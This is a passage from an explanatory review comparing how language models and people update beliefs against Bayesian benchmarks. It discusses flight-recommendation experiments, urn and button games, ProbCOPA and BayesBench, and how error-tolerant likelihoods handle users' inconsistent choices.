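Bayesian teaching about flights also improved the three models' performance on other tasks. Their scores rose from 36–41% to 59–66% on a hotel task with the same structure, and from 43–59% to 69–73% on a shopping task with real product descriptions. Models trained directly on shopping scored 81–84%, so training on flights provided much, but not all, of the benefit.

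The trained models also did better than their teacher, the Bayesian Assistant, when travellers sometimes chose against their own preferences. The Bayesian Assistant permanently eliminates any reward function that conflicts with a choice, so one mistaken choice can eliminate the correct one. In the miniature, if the traveller who dislikes high prices and long flights takes C by mistake, the only reward function left is the exact opposite of theirs. The assistant would then recommend F, the flight this traveller likes least. In the full task, one random choice among the earlier rounds reduced the Bayesian Assistant's accuracy from 81% to 68%, and three reduced it to 42%. Gemma with Bayesian teaching was more accurate than the Bayesian Assistant when between 10% and 60% of choices were inconsistent.

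All three trained models far outscored the human participants, but the models had seen thousands of practice sessions covering every possible traveller, and the participants had seen none. People can improve quickly on one kind of problem when they receive the correct probabilities, as they did in the 1975 urn experiment. Qiu and colleagues leave open how closely people could learn to follow the Bayesian strategy. Showing participants the Bayesian Assistant's guess after each of their own would test this directly.

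Later work extends the method to how a model turns beliefs into choices. *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026) trains a model on a Bayesian teacher's written beliefs. To recommend a film, the model writes down its estimate of the user's preference weights and a score for every candidate, then picks the film it scored highest. This makes it easier to tell an error in belief from an error in choice.

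### Newer models

Qiu and colleagues compared people with models from 2024 and early 2025. None of them is one of the later reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. Prompting Gemma 2 9B to reason step by step did not help it, but that result is a poor guide to what reasoning models can do.

*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on a harder version of the flight task. Each flight had eight features, and the model saw five earlier choices, then could ask the user questions before predicting the next one. The results measure the value of the final choice minus a penalty for each question, so they can't be compared directly with people's 47%.

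Results from other tasks suggest that reasoning greatly improves how models update. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) compared models' beliefs with exact Bayesian ones in a guessing game and a simulated protein experiment. Switching on reasoning brought all three models tested much closer to the Bayesian answer, and one of them, Gemma 4 31B, made mostly consistent updates for up to ten pieces of evidence.

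*Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) also tested people, who pressed buttons to find which of four was biased towards red. The 46 people who finished were right in about 61% of games, compared with 67.8% for the best possible strategy and 25% for guessing. This gives them a normalised score of 0.84, where guessing scores 0 and the best possible strategy scores 1. Several models with extended reasoning matched or exceeded people at drawing conclusions from the evidence they had collected, but people were better at choosing which button to press.

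People scored 0.84 on that task and 0.29 on the flight task, so a human baseline depends heavily on the problem. They came close to the optimum when there were four hypotheses and one kind of evidence, but captured less than a third of the available improvement over guessing when they had to weigh four features at once and there were hundreds of possible travellers. A current reasoning model would probably score well above the older models in the flight table, because it can compare many possible travellers in writing before it answers. We won't know how far above people it would score until someone tests it on the same 48 travellers.

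## People in the user's role: choices that depart from stated preferences

The simulated travellers in the flight task never make mistakes, and those who like expensive flights are as common as those who like cheap ones. To test assistants on real users, Qiu and colleagues recruited 500 people online to act as travellers. Each person rated their preferences for departure time, duration, stops and price on a five-point scale, then chose one of three flights in each of five rounds. The researchers told participants to keep to their stated preferences and made them spend at least 30 seconds on each choice.

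Qiu and colleagues turned each person's ratings into a reward function and checked whether the person chose the flight with the highest total reward. People did so only 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random choice. About 40% of participants chose that flight in at least four of the five rounds.

Some participants probably followed their ratings much more consistently than others. If everyone had followed their ratings 60% of the time, about 34% of participants would have made choices that matched their ratings in four or five rounds. If 40% of participants had always followed their ratings and the rest had picked at random, the average would still be 60%, but about 43% would have matched that often. The actual share was between 34% and 43%.

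### Mistakes or coarse ratings

Qiu and colleagues mention inattention and other biases as possible reasons why someone's choice conflicts with their ratings. The ratings may also describe the person's preferences inaccurately, so the choice isn't necessarily a mistake.

Prices in the published examples run from $100 to $1,000, and flights have zero, one or two stops. Someone who strongly prefers both cheap and non-stop flights gets a weight of −1 on each. One stop and $450 are each half of their respective ranges, so the reward function implies that this person would pay up to $450 more to avoid one stop. Anyone who gives those ratings but reasonably refuses to pay the extra $450 counts as inconsistent. If the person only mildly preferred non-stop flights, the implied figure would be $225, and with no preference it would be zero. A traveller who would pay $100 to avoid a stop doesn't fit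 any of the 624 reward functions exactly.

Showing people the same three flights twice would help separate the two causes. A person who makes the same "inconsistent" choice both times probably intended it.

### How far inconsistency limits an assistant

An assistant that knew a person's ratings and always predicted the option they favoured would have been right 60% of the time. Whether any assistant could do better depends on why people depart from their ratings. Suppose a traveller chooses at random, taking the flight their ratings favour 60% of the time and each of the other two 20% of the time. The favoured flight is always the best guess, and more evidence cannot raise accuracy above 60%. But if the traveller ignores their ratings and always takes the cheapest flight, an assistant that learns from the choices could eventually predict all of them.

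So 60% is the highest accuracy an assistant can reach by following stated preferences, but only a rough guide to what it can reach by learning from choices. All the assistants were substantially less accurate with people than with simulated travellers, which Qiu and colleagues attribute to people's inconsistency. Every model did better with the 40% of participants who were most consistent, which supports this explanation but doesn't settle it, because the ratings also describe those participants best.

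### Why untrained models started well

Language models without the flight training did surprisingly well with real users after one round but did not improve after that. Most participants said they preferred cheaper flights, so a model could do well by guessing what people usually like, without adapting to the individual.

The miniature task with eight travellers shows how much this can help. Flight E has the lowest combined price and duration in the second set, but only two of the eight travellers would choose it, so always recommending E is right 25% of the time. If nobody likes high prices or long flights, only three of the eight travellers remain. Two of them would choose E, so the same recommendation is right 67% of the time, although the assistant has learned nothing about its user.

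Qiu and colleagues tested this explanation with simulated travellers who held the preferences that participants had stated. Without training, Gemma 2 9B was about 60% accurate for these travellers, compared with 37% when all reward functions were equally common. The expectations elicited from the model support the explanation less well, though they may differ from the ones it uses to make recommendations. Before any interaction, it gave a high probability to "no preference" on every feature except stops, where it expected a moderate preference for fewer.

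In another test, the researchers kept people's real choices as the evidence but scored recommendations against their stated preferences. Untrained Gemma started ahead of the trained versions and the Bayesian Assistant, so a test with only one round would have favoured it. It got worse as it saw more choices, and Gemma with Bayesian teaching finished first.

People acting as assistants would probably also do better with real travellers, whose tastes are closer to what the assistants expect, but the study did not pair human assistants with human users.

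### What one mistaken choice does

The Bayesian Assistant did worse with real users than the models trained to imitate it. Its prior gave unusual tastes the same probability as ordinary ones, so it needed evidence to learn that ordinary tastes are more common, while an untrained model started with that assumption. Its likelihood was always 1 or 0, which also made no allowance for users' mistakes.

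In the miniature, the traveller dislikes high prices and long flights equally. Each of the eight reward functions starts with a probability of 12.5%. The traveller should choose A from the first set but chooses C by mistake, then correctly chooses E from the second set. When the first set comes up again, the traveller correctly chooses A.

Under the all-or-nothing rule, the mistake eliminates every reward function except the opposite one, which favors high prices and long flights. The choice of E then eliminates that one too. Every probability is now zero, so Bayes' rule can't rescale them to sum to 1.

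Now suppose the assistant assumes that travellers take their best flight 80% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. It multiplies a function's weight by 0.8 if the chosen flight is the best one under that function, and by 0.1 otherwise. After the traveller chooses C, the opposite function has a weight of 0.8 and the other seven have 0.1 each, so the true function's probability falls to 0.1/1.5, or 7%, but can still recover.

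| Probability of each reward function | Start | After C (mistake) | After E | After A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True function, all-or-nothing rule | 12.5% | 0% | none left | none left |
| True function, allowing for error | 12.5% | 7% | 28% | 60% |
| Opposite function, allowing for error | 12.5% | 53% | 28% | 8% |

Allowing for mistakes slows learning when users don't make any. If the traveller had correctly chosen A and then E, the all-or-nothing rule would have given the right answer a probability of 100%, while the tolerant rule would have given it only 65%.

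The all-or-nothing rule was clearly a bad choice for the 500 participants. About 60% of them departed from their ratings at least twice in five rounds, and therefore at least once in the first four. For these participants, the Bayesian Assistant had ruled out the stated reward function before the fifth choice.

Qiu and colleagues conclude that trained language models are more robust to noise than symbolic models, which are programs with explicit rules, such as the Bayesian Assistant. Their comparison supports this only for a symbolic model that assumes no noise. Changing that model's probabilities of 1 and 0 to 0.8 and 0.1 would be a simple fix, and the trained models might not outperform the fixed version.

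### How people read other people's choices

Human observers seem to allow for error without being told to. Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2017), in *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making*, asked participants to rank 47 choices by how strongly each suggested that the chooser liked a candy, X. Taking a single X over a bag of four other candies is strong evidence, while taking X and three other candies over a single candy is weak evidence, because almost anyone would do that whatever they thought of X.

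Their model first specifies how preferences lead to choices, then uses Bayes' rule to work backwards. An option's utility U is the sum of the utilities of its contents, and the chance of choosing it is

probability of choosing option j = exp(U of option j) / sum of exp(U) over all options

Under this rule, people make more mistakes when the options are nearly equal. If U is ten times a flight's score in the miniature, the traveller who dislikes high prices and long flights would choose correctly 67% of the time from the first set, where the scores are close, and 99% of the time from the second, where E is far ahead. An assistant using this rule would treat the mistaken choice of C as weaker evidence than a fixed error rate implies.

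The model's ranking correlated at 0.98 with people's average ranking, and at 0.90 in a version that used electric shocks instead of candy. The researchers did not adjust the model to fit the answers. Individual answers in the shock version were less orderly, and for 21 of the 39 people, a rule fitted to that person and based on one feature of the choice did better than the model.

A ranking also can't show underinference, because someone who revised their beliefs by only a third of the correct amount after every choice could still rank the choices correctly. So high correlations here are compatible with people's poor scores as flight assistants, where they had to weigh four features and combine several rounds of evidence.

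In a later experiment, Jern and colleagues tested whether observers expect others always to choose what they like best. Thirty participants compared eight pairs of choices that would be equally informative if choosers never erred. In some pairs, one person had made the same choice more often than the other. Under an all-or-nothing likelihood, repeating a choice adds no evidence, because it only multiplies the surviving probabilities by 1 again. Under the 0.8 and 0.1 rule, each repetition multiplies the odds of the reward functions that fit the choice, relative to the rest, by eight. Participants treated repetition as stronger evidence, and their average judgement favoured the error-tolerant model in all eight pairs. In this respect, their view of users was more realistic than the Bayesian Assistant's.

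### Models that expect users to be rational

Language models may assume that people choose more rationally than they do. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, asked models to predict people's choices in 9,831 problems involving gambles. A typical problem might offer $40 for certain or a 50% chance of $100. The gamble has the higher expected value, $50, but many people would take the $40.

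When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with always choosing the option with the higher expected value. People's choices correlated with that strategy at 0.48. GPT-4o's predictions were still informative, correlating at 0.61 with what people chose. They came closer to people's choices when Liu and colleagues asked the model to predict what monkeys would do instead of people.

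Liu and colleagues also gave models the 47 choices from Jern and colleagues' study. GPT-4o's inferences correlated with people's at 0.97 for candy and 0.87 for shocks. They take the earlier work to mean that people see others as almost perfectly rational, and conclude that models do too. But Jern and colleagues' participants expected others to choose imperfectly, so the evidence supports the weaker claim that people expect others to choose better options more often. Liu and colleagues had no human predictions for the gambles, so their data can't show whether people would have made the same error as GPT-4o.

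When people's choices depart from expected value, they often follow a pattern, such as avoiding risk when a gain is likely. An assistant can learn these patterns, but it can only make allowances for random mistakes. An assistant that expects strict rationality may do neither, and may conclude from one careless choice of an expensive flight that the user prefers expensive flights.

Later studies mostly examine models' own choices, so they are only indirect evidence of how models predict users' choices. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) finds that reasoning models maximise expected gains when given no explicit instructions. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) find that more advanced models give more human-like answers to questions about preferences, but that large advanced models often give rational answers to questions about beliefs. The review in *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026) places models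 between human biases and economic rationality. The strong result for GPT-4o therefore may not hold for current models, and their predictions of users' choices need to be tested separately.

### When the benchmark is an upper bound

A Bayesian benchmark is an upper bound only if its assumptions about users hold. Qiu and colleagues built the simulated travellers to match the Bayesian Assistant's prior and likelihood, which makes its 81% a sensible standard for that task. The 500 participants matched neither, so a model or a person could outperform the Bayesian Assistant with them.

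A fairer benchmark for real travellers would take its prior from other participants' ratings and estimate how often people's choices depart from their own ratings. Running it on the existing data would show how much of the trained models' lead came from the Bayesian Assistant's unrealistic assumptions.

Researchers would still have to decide whether the assistant should predict what users will choose or recommend what they want. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman point out that people act on false beliefs, plan poorly and choose inconsistently over time, so their choices may not reflect what they value. For example, a traveller who wants a short flight might pick a 16-hour one because they misread the duration. An assistant scored on accuracy would get credit for predicting that mistake but none for recommending the short flight, although the traveller would probably prefer that advice.

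## The same tasks given to people and to language models

Other researchers have given people and language models the same problems. Models do best when a problem states every probability and the answer can be calculated from them. They do less well when they have to decide which evidence to collect, or when their answers are scored against the range of judgements that people give.

### Cages, cups and GPT models

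Mu and colleagues reanalysed human data from four older experiments and gave the problems from three of them to OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. In one of the three, by El-Gamal and Grether, 79 students at the University of Wisconsin guessed which cage a sample of six balls came from. The cages were the same as in the California experiment, but the prior probability of cage A was 30%, 40%, 60% or 70%. Charles Holt and Angela Smith ran the other two, in which they showed participants up to four draws from one of two cups and asked how likely it was that the draws came from cup A.

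Holt and Smith used a payment rule that rewards honest answers. The participant states a probability that the cup was A, and the experimenter then draws a random number between 0% and 100%. When the number is below the stated probability, the participant wins a prize if the cup was A. Otherwise, the participant wins the prize with a chance equal to the random number. Someone who believes 70% but says 50% gets a worse chance of winning, by their own estimate, whenever the number falls between the two. If the number is 60%, for example, they get a 60% chance of the prize instead of the 70% chance they believe a bet on cup A would give them.

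Mu and colleagues kept this rule in the models' instructions. They treated each model as a school and each temperature setting as a student; temperature controls how random a model's output is. The models could write out their reasoning before answering. The table gives decision efficiency, which is the expected rate of correct choices divided by the Bayesian benchmark's rate.

| | Wisconsin cages | Holt and Smith's laboratory cups |
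|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 84.9% | 75.0% |
| GPT-4 | 96.0% | 93.0% |
| People | 96.5% | 96.0% |
| GPT-4o | 97.5% | 99.4% |

The 96% figure for people holds only for these two groups. Efficiency was 93% among the California students and 91% in Holt and Smith's online experiment. For the California students, 93% efficiency means being correct about 65% of the time, a normalised score of 0.75.

If the four Wisconsin priors came up equally often, someone who ignored the balls and always named the cage favoured by the prior would have an efficiency of 92%, higher than GPT-3.5's 84.9%.

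GPT-4 matched people in Wisconsin but did clearly worse than the 22 people in Holt and Smith's laboratory. It would have done better than the online participants, since the models' answers hardly differed between the laboratory and online versions. GPT-4 was therefore above or below human level on the cups task depending on which people we compare it with.

GPT-4o's lead in Wisconsin was one percentage point, slightly less than twice its standard error, so it could be due to chance. Its lead on the cups task was much clearer. Some of the Wisconsin students did better than GPT-4o. Mu and colleagues sorted them into three types by their pattern of choices, and the best type had an efficiency of 99.5%.

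These results are now mainly of historical interest, since GPT-4o came out in 2024. In a limited test, o1, an early reasoning model, was already close to 100% efficient. Problems of this kind are no longer very useful for comparing the best models with people.

### Errors in the models' written answers

Researchers can search the models' written answers for the step that went wrong. Mu and colleagues had a later model, o3-mini, check 500 answers from each GPT model on the Wisconsin problems, and they reviewed 50 per model by hand.

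| Share of answers with each error | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored the prior | 82.4% | 1.4% | 0.6% |
| Miscalculated the likelihood | 70.0% | 67.8% | 13.6% |
| Wrong posterior | 98.4% | 72.0% | 21.8% |
| Final choice contradicted the reasoning | 4.4% | 3.0% | 4.6% |
| Named the wrong cage | 35.2% | 14.2% | 9.2% |

GPT-3.5 usually compared the sample with the contents of the two cages and ignored the prior, which is complete base-rate neglect. GPT-4 used both the prior and the sample but got the arithmetic wrong. GPT-4o used both and mostly got the arithmetic right.

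GPT-3.5 had the wrong posterior in almost every answer but named the wrong cage in only about a third of them, so scoring only its choices would have missed most of its errors.

GPT-4o also sometimes failed at the last step, making a choice that contradicted the probability it had calculated. In one answer, it correctly calculated the probability of cage A as 2,612,736/4,200,459, or 62%, but chose cage B. In the sample that the researchers graded by hand, this happened in seven of the 17 answers that left the probability as a fraction and at most one of the 33 that gave a decimal.

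A model's written reasoning doesn't always describe the process that produced its answer, so these error rates are better evidence about what the models wrote than about what they computed internally. But the writing and the computation seem fairly closely connected here, since the models with fewer written errors also made better choices.

The experiments are also limited as a guide to assistants because participants never found out whether they had chosen the right cage. El-Gamal and Grether apparently withheld this feedback to keep people from changing their approach partway through, and Mu and colleagues found only small improvements from the first third of the California trials to the last. An assistant usually does get feedback, and these results don't show how well people or models would use it.

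The models may also have seen these problems in training, because the experiments were published between 1995 and 2009. GPT-4 is unlikely to have simply memorised the answers, since it got most of the posteriors wrong. More plausibly, the models had an advantage because they had learned the method from many textbook problems of the same type, while the students received no training in it.

Mu and colleagues reworded 100 of the problems, replacing cages and balls with ponds and fish. The share of choices that agreed with Bayes' rule fell from 85% to 83% for GPT-4 and from 94% to 92% for GPT-4o, differences small enough to be chance. This suggests that the models didn't depend on the familiar wording. But the numbers in the problems stayed the same, and a drop of several points could easily go undetected in a sample of 100.

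### Collecting evidence and drawing conclusions from it

An assistant can often ask a question before it gives advice, so it has to choose evidence as well as interpret it. The four-button game of Guiomar and colleagues measures these two abilities separately. One button shows red 90% of the time, and the other three show red half the time. The player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds and then names the biased one. Up to three buttons are unavailable in any round, so players need a second choice.

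Bayes' rule is easy to apply here. Each button starts with a weight of 1. A red multiplies the pressed button's weight by 1.8 (0.9/0.5), and a green multiplies it by 0.2 (0.1/0.5). Dividing each weight by the sum of all four gives the probabilities. One green therefore more than cancels two reds and almost cancels three.

The paper includes the record of a 15-round game in which A was the biased button. The last column shows the beliefs of a player who forgets.

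| Button | Red | Green | Weight | Probability | Probability for a player who forgets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 1.17 | 44% | 26% |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0.36 | 14% | 31% |
| C | 5 | 2 | 0.76 | 29% | 17% |
| D | 1 | 1 | 0.36 | 14% | 26% |

A is the best answer, although C showed more reds. OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b chose C when it reasoned briefly, noting only that C had come up red twice. With extended reasoning, it counted every press and chose A, because 75% of A's results were red, compared with 71% of C's. Choosing the button with the highest proportion of reds works here, but it isn't Bayes' rule. It would mean choosing a button with one red in one press (a weight of 1.8) over a button with five reds in six (a weight of 3.8). People in urn experiments similarly attend to the proportion of red chips and neglect the size of the sample.

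The best way to collect evidence in this game is to press the available button that is currently most likely to be the biased one. In the example, the player broke this rule three times, pressing B, A and D in rounds 3, 7 and 9 when C was available and more probable. One of those presses gave the first sign that the answer might be A, so a poor choice can still turn out well in a single game.

Guiomar and colleagues divide each player's shortfall over many games into two parts. They calculate how often the player would have won by always naming the most probable button, given the samples the player collected. People would have won about 66.5% of games this way, compared with 68% for the optimal player, and this 1.5-point difference is the sampling loss. People actually won about 61% of games, and the remaining 5.8 points are the inference loss.

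| | Sampling loss | Inference loss | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.5 points | 5.8 points | 61% |
| Average of eight models with extended reasoning | 5.1 points | 2.9 points | 60% |
| GPT-5 mini with extended reasoning | 4.1 points | 1.2 points | 63% |
| GPT-5 with extended reasoning | 6.4 points | 1.9 points | 60% |
| GPT-5 with little reasoning | 7.3 points | 15.6 points | 45% |

People and reasoning models won about equally often, but for different reasons. Six of the eight models had a clearly smaller inference loss than people. All eight had a larger sampling loss, although the difference for Gemini 2.5 Pro (2.8 points, against 1.5 for people) could be due to chance.

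Extended reasoning helped mostly with inference, where it cut the average loss by 10.9 points, compared with 3.0 for sampling. The amount of reasoning doesn't explain this difference, because with extended reasoning gpt-oss-20b wrote roughly 8,000 to 12,000 tokens (short pieces of text) in each sampling round and only 2,000 to 5,000 before its final answer. Training on human behaviour didn't help. The Centaur models, which other researchers trained on data from psychology experiments, performed near chance.

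The comparisons with people are somewhat less certain than the paper's tests imply. Those tests treat the 4,600 human games as independent, but the games came from 46 people, whose success rates ranged from about 37% to 77%. The results also exclude the four people who didn't finish. The large differences in inference loss would probably still be significant under a stricter test, but some of the smaller differences in sampling loss might not be.

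### How much players remember

To explain these losses, Guiomar and colleagues fitted a model of behaviour to each player's choices, with one fit for all the people together. Its memory parameter, β, determines how much each sample counts by the end of the game. At zero, every sample counts fully. When β is positive, older samples fade, and a sample that is k rounds old has a weight of

weight = exp(−β × k)

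When β is negative, the earliest samples count most and later ones add less and less.

The estimate for people was 0.081, so each sample counts about 92% as much as the next, and the first of 15 counts about a third as much as the last. This is similar to the fading in urn experiments, where people gave their earlier beliefs an average weight of 0.88 in each round.

Even this much forgetting can change an answer. In the last column of the example table, which applies people's β to the same 15 presses, B becomes the favourite at 31%. This is because B's one green came in round 3 and has lost most of its weight, while A's only green came in the final round and counts in full.

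For the eight models with extended reasoning, β was between −0.06 and 0.01, which is close to perfect memory. With little reasoning, gpt-oss-20b had a β of −2.3, so the second sample counted only a tenth as much as the first. That fits its answer in the example, which mentioned only C's first two reds.

The fitted model also estimates how consistently players act on their beliefs. For the final answer, people's value was 1.7. A player with this value and perfect memory would name A in the example only about 57% of the time, whereas the optimal player always would. The language models' values were similar or slightly higher. For sampling, the value was 1.7 for people, 0.4 to 0.8 for the language models and 3.8 for the optimal player, so people's beliefs influenced which button they pressed next much more than the language models' beliefs did.

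Differences between the two versions of the game may account for part of the sampling gap. People played on a screen that blocked unavailable buttons, while the models played in text and sometimes wasted a round by naming an unavailable button or giving no usable answer. But wasted rounds can't be the whole explanation, because people followed the best sampling rule more closely than the models did even when the comparison included only valid presses.

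People played in a live, hour-long competition, which may have made them try harder than typical online participants. The results cover only one version of the game and models from 2025 or earlier. Newer models may have narrowed the gap in sampling.

### Updating beliefs about people

Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, used problems in which respondents had to supply the probabilities themselves, unlike in the button game, where everyone knows them. They gave GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet the questions from a 2019 study of people by Cao and colleagues and compared the models' answers with the original human data.

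Respondents are told that a man and a woman work at the same hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse. They state the chance that the man is the doctor. They then learn that one of the two (for example, the woman) recently performed surgery, and they answer again. They also estimate what share of female doctors and of female nurses perform surgery. These estimates give a likelihood ratio, so the researchers can compare each respondent's second answer with the one implied by the respondent's own figures.

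Suppose someone starts with a 30% chance that the woman is the doctor, and thinks that 60% of female doctors and 5% of female nurses perform surgery. The likelihood ratio is 12, so learning that the woman performs surgery should raise the odds that she is the doctor from 3:7 to 36:7, a probability of 84%. This benchmark tests whether a person's beliefs are consistent with each other, not whether the estimates are true.

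The 294 people gave answers close to those their own estimates implied. The models also updated in the right direction, but in at least 99% of sessions they estimated the share of nurses who perform surgery at exactly zero. That estimate makes the likelihood ratio infinite, so the only consistent answer is 100%. Claude always answered 100% when it estimated the shares first, but its median answer was 95% when it estimated them afterwards. People's answers also depended on the order of the questions, though less strongly.

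The researchers then tested how respondents judge someone else's reasoning. First, 348 people and each model, in 840 sessions, solved a similar problem about a pilot and a flight attendant. They then read about "Person X", who had learned that a man and a woman had both performed surgery and said that the man was more likely to be a doctor. Respondents rated this statement from 1 to 7 for fairness, justice, accuracy and intelligence.

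People's median ratings were 3 or 4, GPT-4o's were 2, and Claude's were 1. Vitali and Banaji call this hypocrisy, because the respondents condemned someone else for using gender in an estimate just after doing so themselves.

The charge applies more to people than to the models. With the figures in the example above, Person X is right, because a man who performed surgery has a 97% chance of being the doctor, compared with 84% for a woman. But if no nurse ever performs surgery, as the models almost always answered, both are certain to be doctors and Person X is wrong. The models' low ratings for accuracy are therefore consistent with their answers about surgery. Their ratings for fairness and justice are moral judgements, which Bayes' rule can't assess.

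The models' judgements also varied less with the occupation. People objected less when Person X made the same kind of statement about butchers, firefighters or construction workers, but the models strongly condemned all of these statements. In a version where respondents could give Person X up to 30 cents, Claude gave nothing to a Person X who favoured the man and 15 cents to one who called the two equally likely. GPT-4o gave about 14 and 15 cents respectively, so its harsh ratings barely affected how much imaginary money it gave.

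### Everyday inferences without a right answer

Assistants often have to make judgments where there are no stated probabilities and no correct answer. *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (Kamath, Madathil and colleagues, 2026) collects 210 such cases in a dataset called ProbCOPA. Each has a short premise, such as a drought, and a possible result, such as the crops perishing or the water becoming contaminated. Between 25 and 30 people rated how likely each result was, from 0 to 100. Eight reasoning models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, answered each question 30 times.

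The cases had no correct answers, so the researchers needed another standard and asked new groups of people to rate 30 of them. The average ratings of the old and new groups correlated at 0.98. Individuals disagreed about many cases, but the pattern of their disagreement was stable, so it makes sense to ask whether a model can reproduce it.

Kamath and colleagues measured the difference between two sets of answers by how far the ratings in one would have to move, on average, to match the other. If three people answer 40, 50 and 60 and a model answers 80 every time, the distance is 30 points. The models' answers were much further from people's answers than those of the new groups of people were. Pooling the answers of all eight models reduced the distance, but not to the human level.

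The models mostly agreed with people about results that people found very likely or very unlikely, but for cases in between, they still tended to choose a high or low number. Their answers also varied less than people's. With Gemini 3, this was true in all 210 cases. Raising the temperature, asking the models to adopt different personas, or increasing their reasoning effort did not fix either problem. As the temperature rose, some models began producing endless random text before their answers became as varied as people's.

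The models' answers varied less than people's partly because the comparison was uneven. The human answers came from about 28 people, each with their own experience of droughts and traffic, while a model's 30 answers all came from the same system. One person answering the same question 30 times would probably also vary less than a crowd. The finding matters to researchers who want to simulate human participants, because it shows that these models are poor substitutes for a population, but it doesn't show that they judge probabilities worse than an individual does.

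The models' tendency to avoid the middle of the scale is harder to explain this way, because it also appears in their typical answers. This could be a problem in an assistant, which might treat a 50% chance that a user minds a stopover as if it were 80%. But ProbCOPA can't show whether the people or the models were more accurate, because nobody measured the true frequencies, such as how often droughts contaminate the water.

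### Which features favour people and which favour models

Models that can reason in writing have an advantage when a task states the probabilities, because the problem becomes a calculation. They also have an advantage when the evidence comes in a long series, because the text of the conversation stays in front of them, while a person who takes no notes has to remember it. These two advantages together probably explain why reasoning models did better than people at inference in the button game.

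In that game, people were still better than the models at choosing what to find out next, though only by a few points. Older models showed a related weakness in the flight experiment, where their recommendations were often worse than their own stated beliefs would have allowed. Extended reasoning seems to have largely solved this for final answers, but less so for the choices made along the way. This could matter for assistants that have to decide which question to ask a user, although asking good questions is much harder than pressing buttons.

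People also have an advantage when a task depends on what other people would think, as in ProbCOPA. Human answers are the standard in such tasks, so a model can score worse than people without making any error in probability.

People seem to struggle most when they have to weigh many features at once, since they did much worse in the flight experiment than in the button game. The tasks differ in other ways, so the number of hypotheses may not be the only reason. A fairer test would keep the button game's rules, increase the number of buttons from four to forty, and have the same people and models play both versions.

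## Tests of language models without human participants

Most studies of how language models update on evidence compare them only with the Bayesian benchmark. Some find that models revise their beliefs too little, and others find that they revise them too much. Part of this disagreement comes from differences in how researchers work out what a model believes.

### Reading a model's beliefs

The simplest way to measure a model's beliefs is to ask it for a probability. Researchers can also pose a multiple-choice question and look at the probabilities the model computes for the tokens "A" and "B" before it answers. Probes, the simple classifiers used in the flight studies, estimate beliefs from a model's internal activity. Researchers can also infer beliefs from actions, such as which bets the model accepts.

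These methods can give different answers for the same belief. Suppose a coin lands heads in seven of ten flips. If every bias was equally likely beforehand, the chance of heads on the next flip is (7 + 1)/(10 + 2), or 67%, by Bayes' rule, and a model asked for that chance should say so. But if the model is told to predict the next flip, "heads" is always the better answer, so its token probability for "heads" could reasonably be close to 100%.

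Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether one underlying number, treated as the model's belief, could account for its different answers about a case. They asked models for 16 probabilities, ratings and decisions about each of 500 cases in medicine, a social deduction game and social science. For the most capable models, a single inferred belief predicted the answers well, and stated probabilities were good measures of it. Weaker models were much less consistent. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) proposes another check. If a model's stated probability captures all the information the model used, then also knowing its action should not help predict the true outcome.

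Even an accurate probability doesn't show how much evidence is behind it. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) tests this distinction with coins. Two heads in three flips and 11 heads in 18 both justify an estimate of 60% for heads, but one more head should raise the first estimate to 67% and the second only to 62%.

### BayesBench

Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *BayesBench*, adapted the experiments with bags of poker chips to conversations with language models. They tested seven models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 3 billion to 70 billion parameters, on three tasks:

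- **Estimation:** the model sees up to 100 flips of a coin and estimates its bias.
- **Prediction:** the model sees 50 film ratings, infers which of four types of viewer gave them and predicts the viewer's rating of another film.
- **Prediction from coloured accounts:** the model judges a social dispute or a medical case from a user who may exaggerate, play down or defend something.

The researchers read the model's beliefs from the token probabilities of multiple-choice answers, rotating the options to cancel out any preference for a particular letter. They measured absolute error, which is the gap between the model's average estimate and the correct one, and total variation distance, which is the share of probability that would have to move to turn the model's distribution into the Bayesian one.

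The absolute error in the average rating can be zero even when the total variation distance is large. Suppose Bayes' rule gives one to five stars probabilities of 10%, 20%, 40%, 20% and 10%, and a model puts 100% on three stars. Both averages are three stars, so the absolute error is zero, but the total variation distance is 60%.

In the coin task, the models usually updated in the right direction, but smaller models often stayed too close to 50% and larger ones often went too far towards 0% or 100%. In the film task, larger models inferred the viewer's type better but did not predict ratings better. From the smallest to the largest Llama model, the distance from the Bayesian answer fell from 61% to 45% for the viewer's type but rose from 28% to 53% for the rating.

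Samanta and colleagues conclude that larger models infer more but don't reliably use it in their predictions. Larger models may instead put more of their token probability on their best guess, which would increase the distance even if the guess was good. The coin question has the same problem, because its instruction was to "Predict the next flip". The film benchmark also used more information than the models had, since they saw only each type's average rating for each film.

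The third task has no exact Bayesian answer, so the researchers checked whether models reached the same judgement from the same facts. Models that talked with a person involved in a dispute were less likely to blame that person than models that only read the facts. This bias shrank in larger models as more evidence arrived. Models often mistook urgent medical cases for emergencies, even when patients described their symptoms accurately.

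### Consistency with a model's own likelihoods

Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, derived the benchmark from the model's own probabilities. In one example, a speaker is about to name a favourite author, either Shakespeare or Jane Austen, and the evidence is that the speaker prefers "social observers". The researchers measured the probability the model assigned to each name before and after this evidence, and to the evidence given each name. The ratio of the second pair of probabilities determines the update that Bayes' rule requires.

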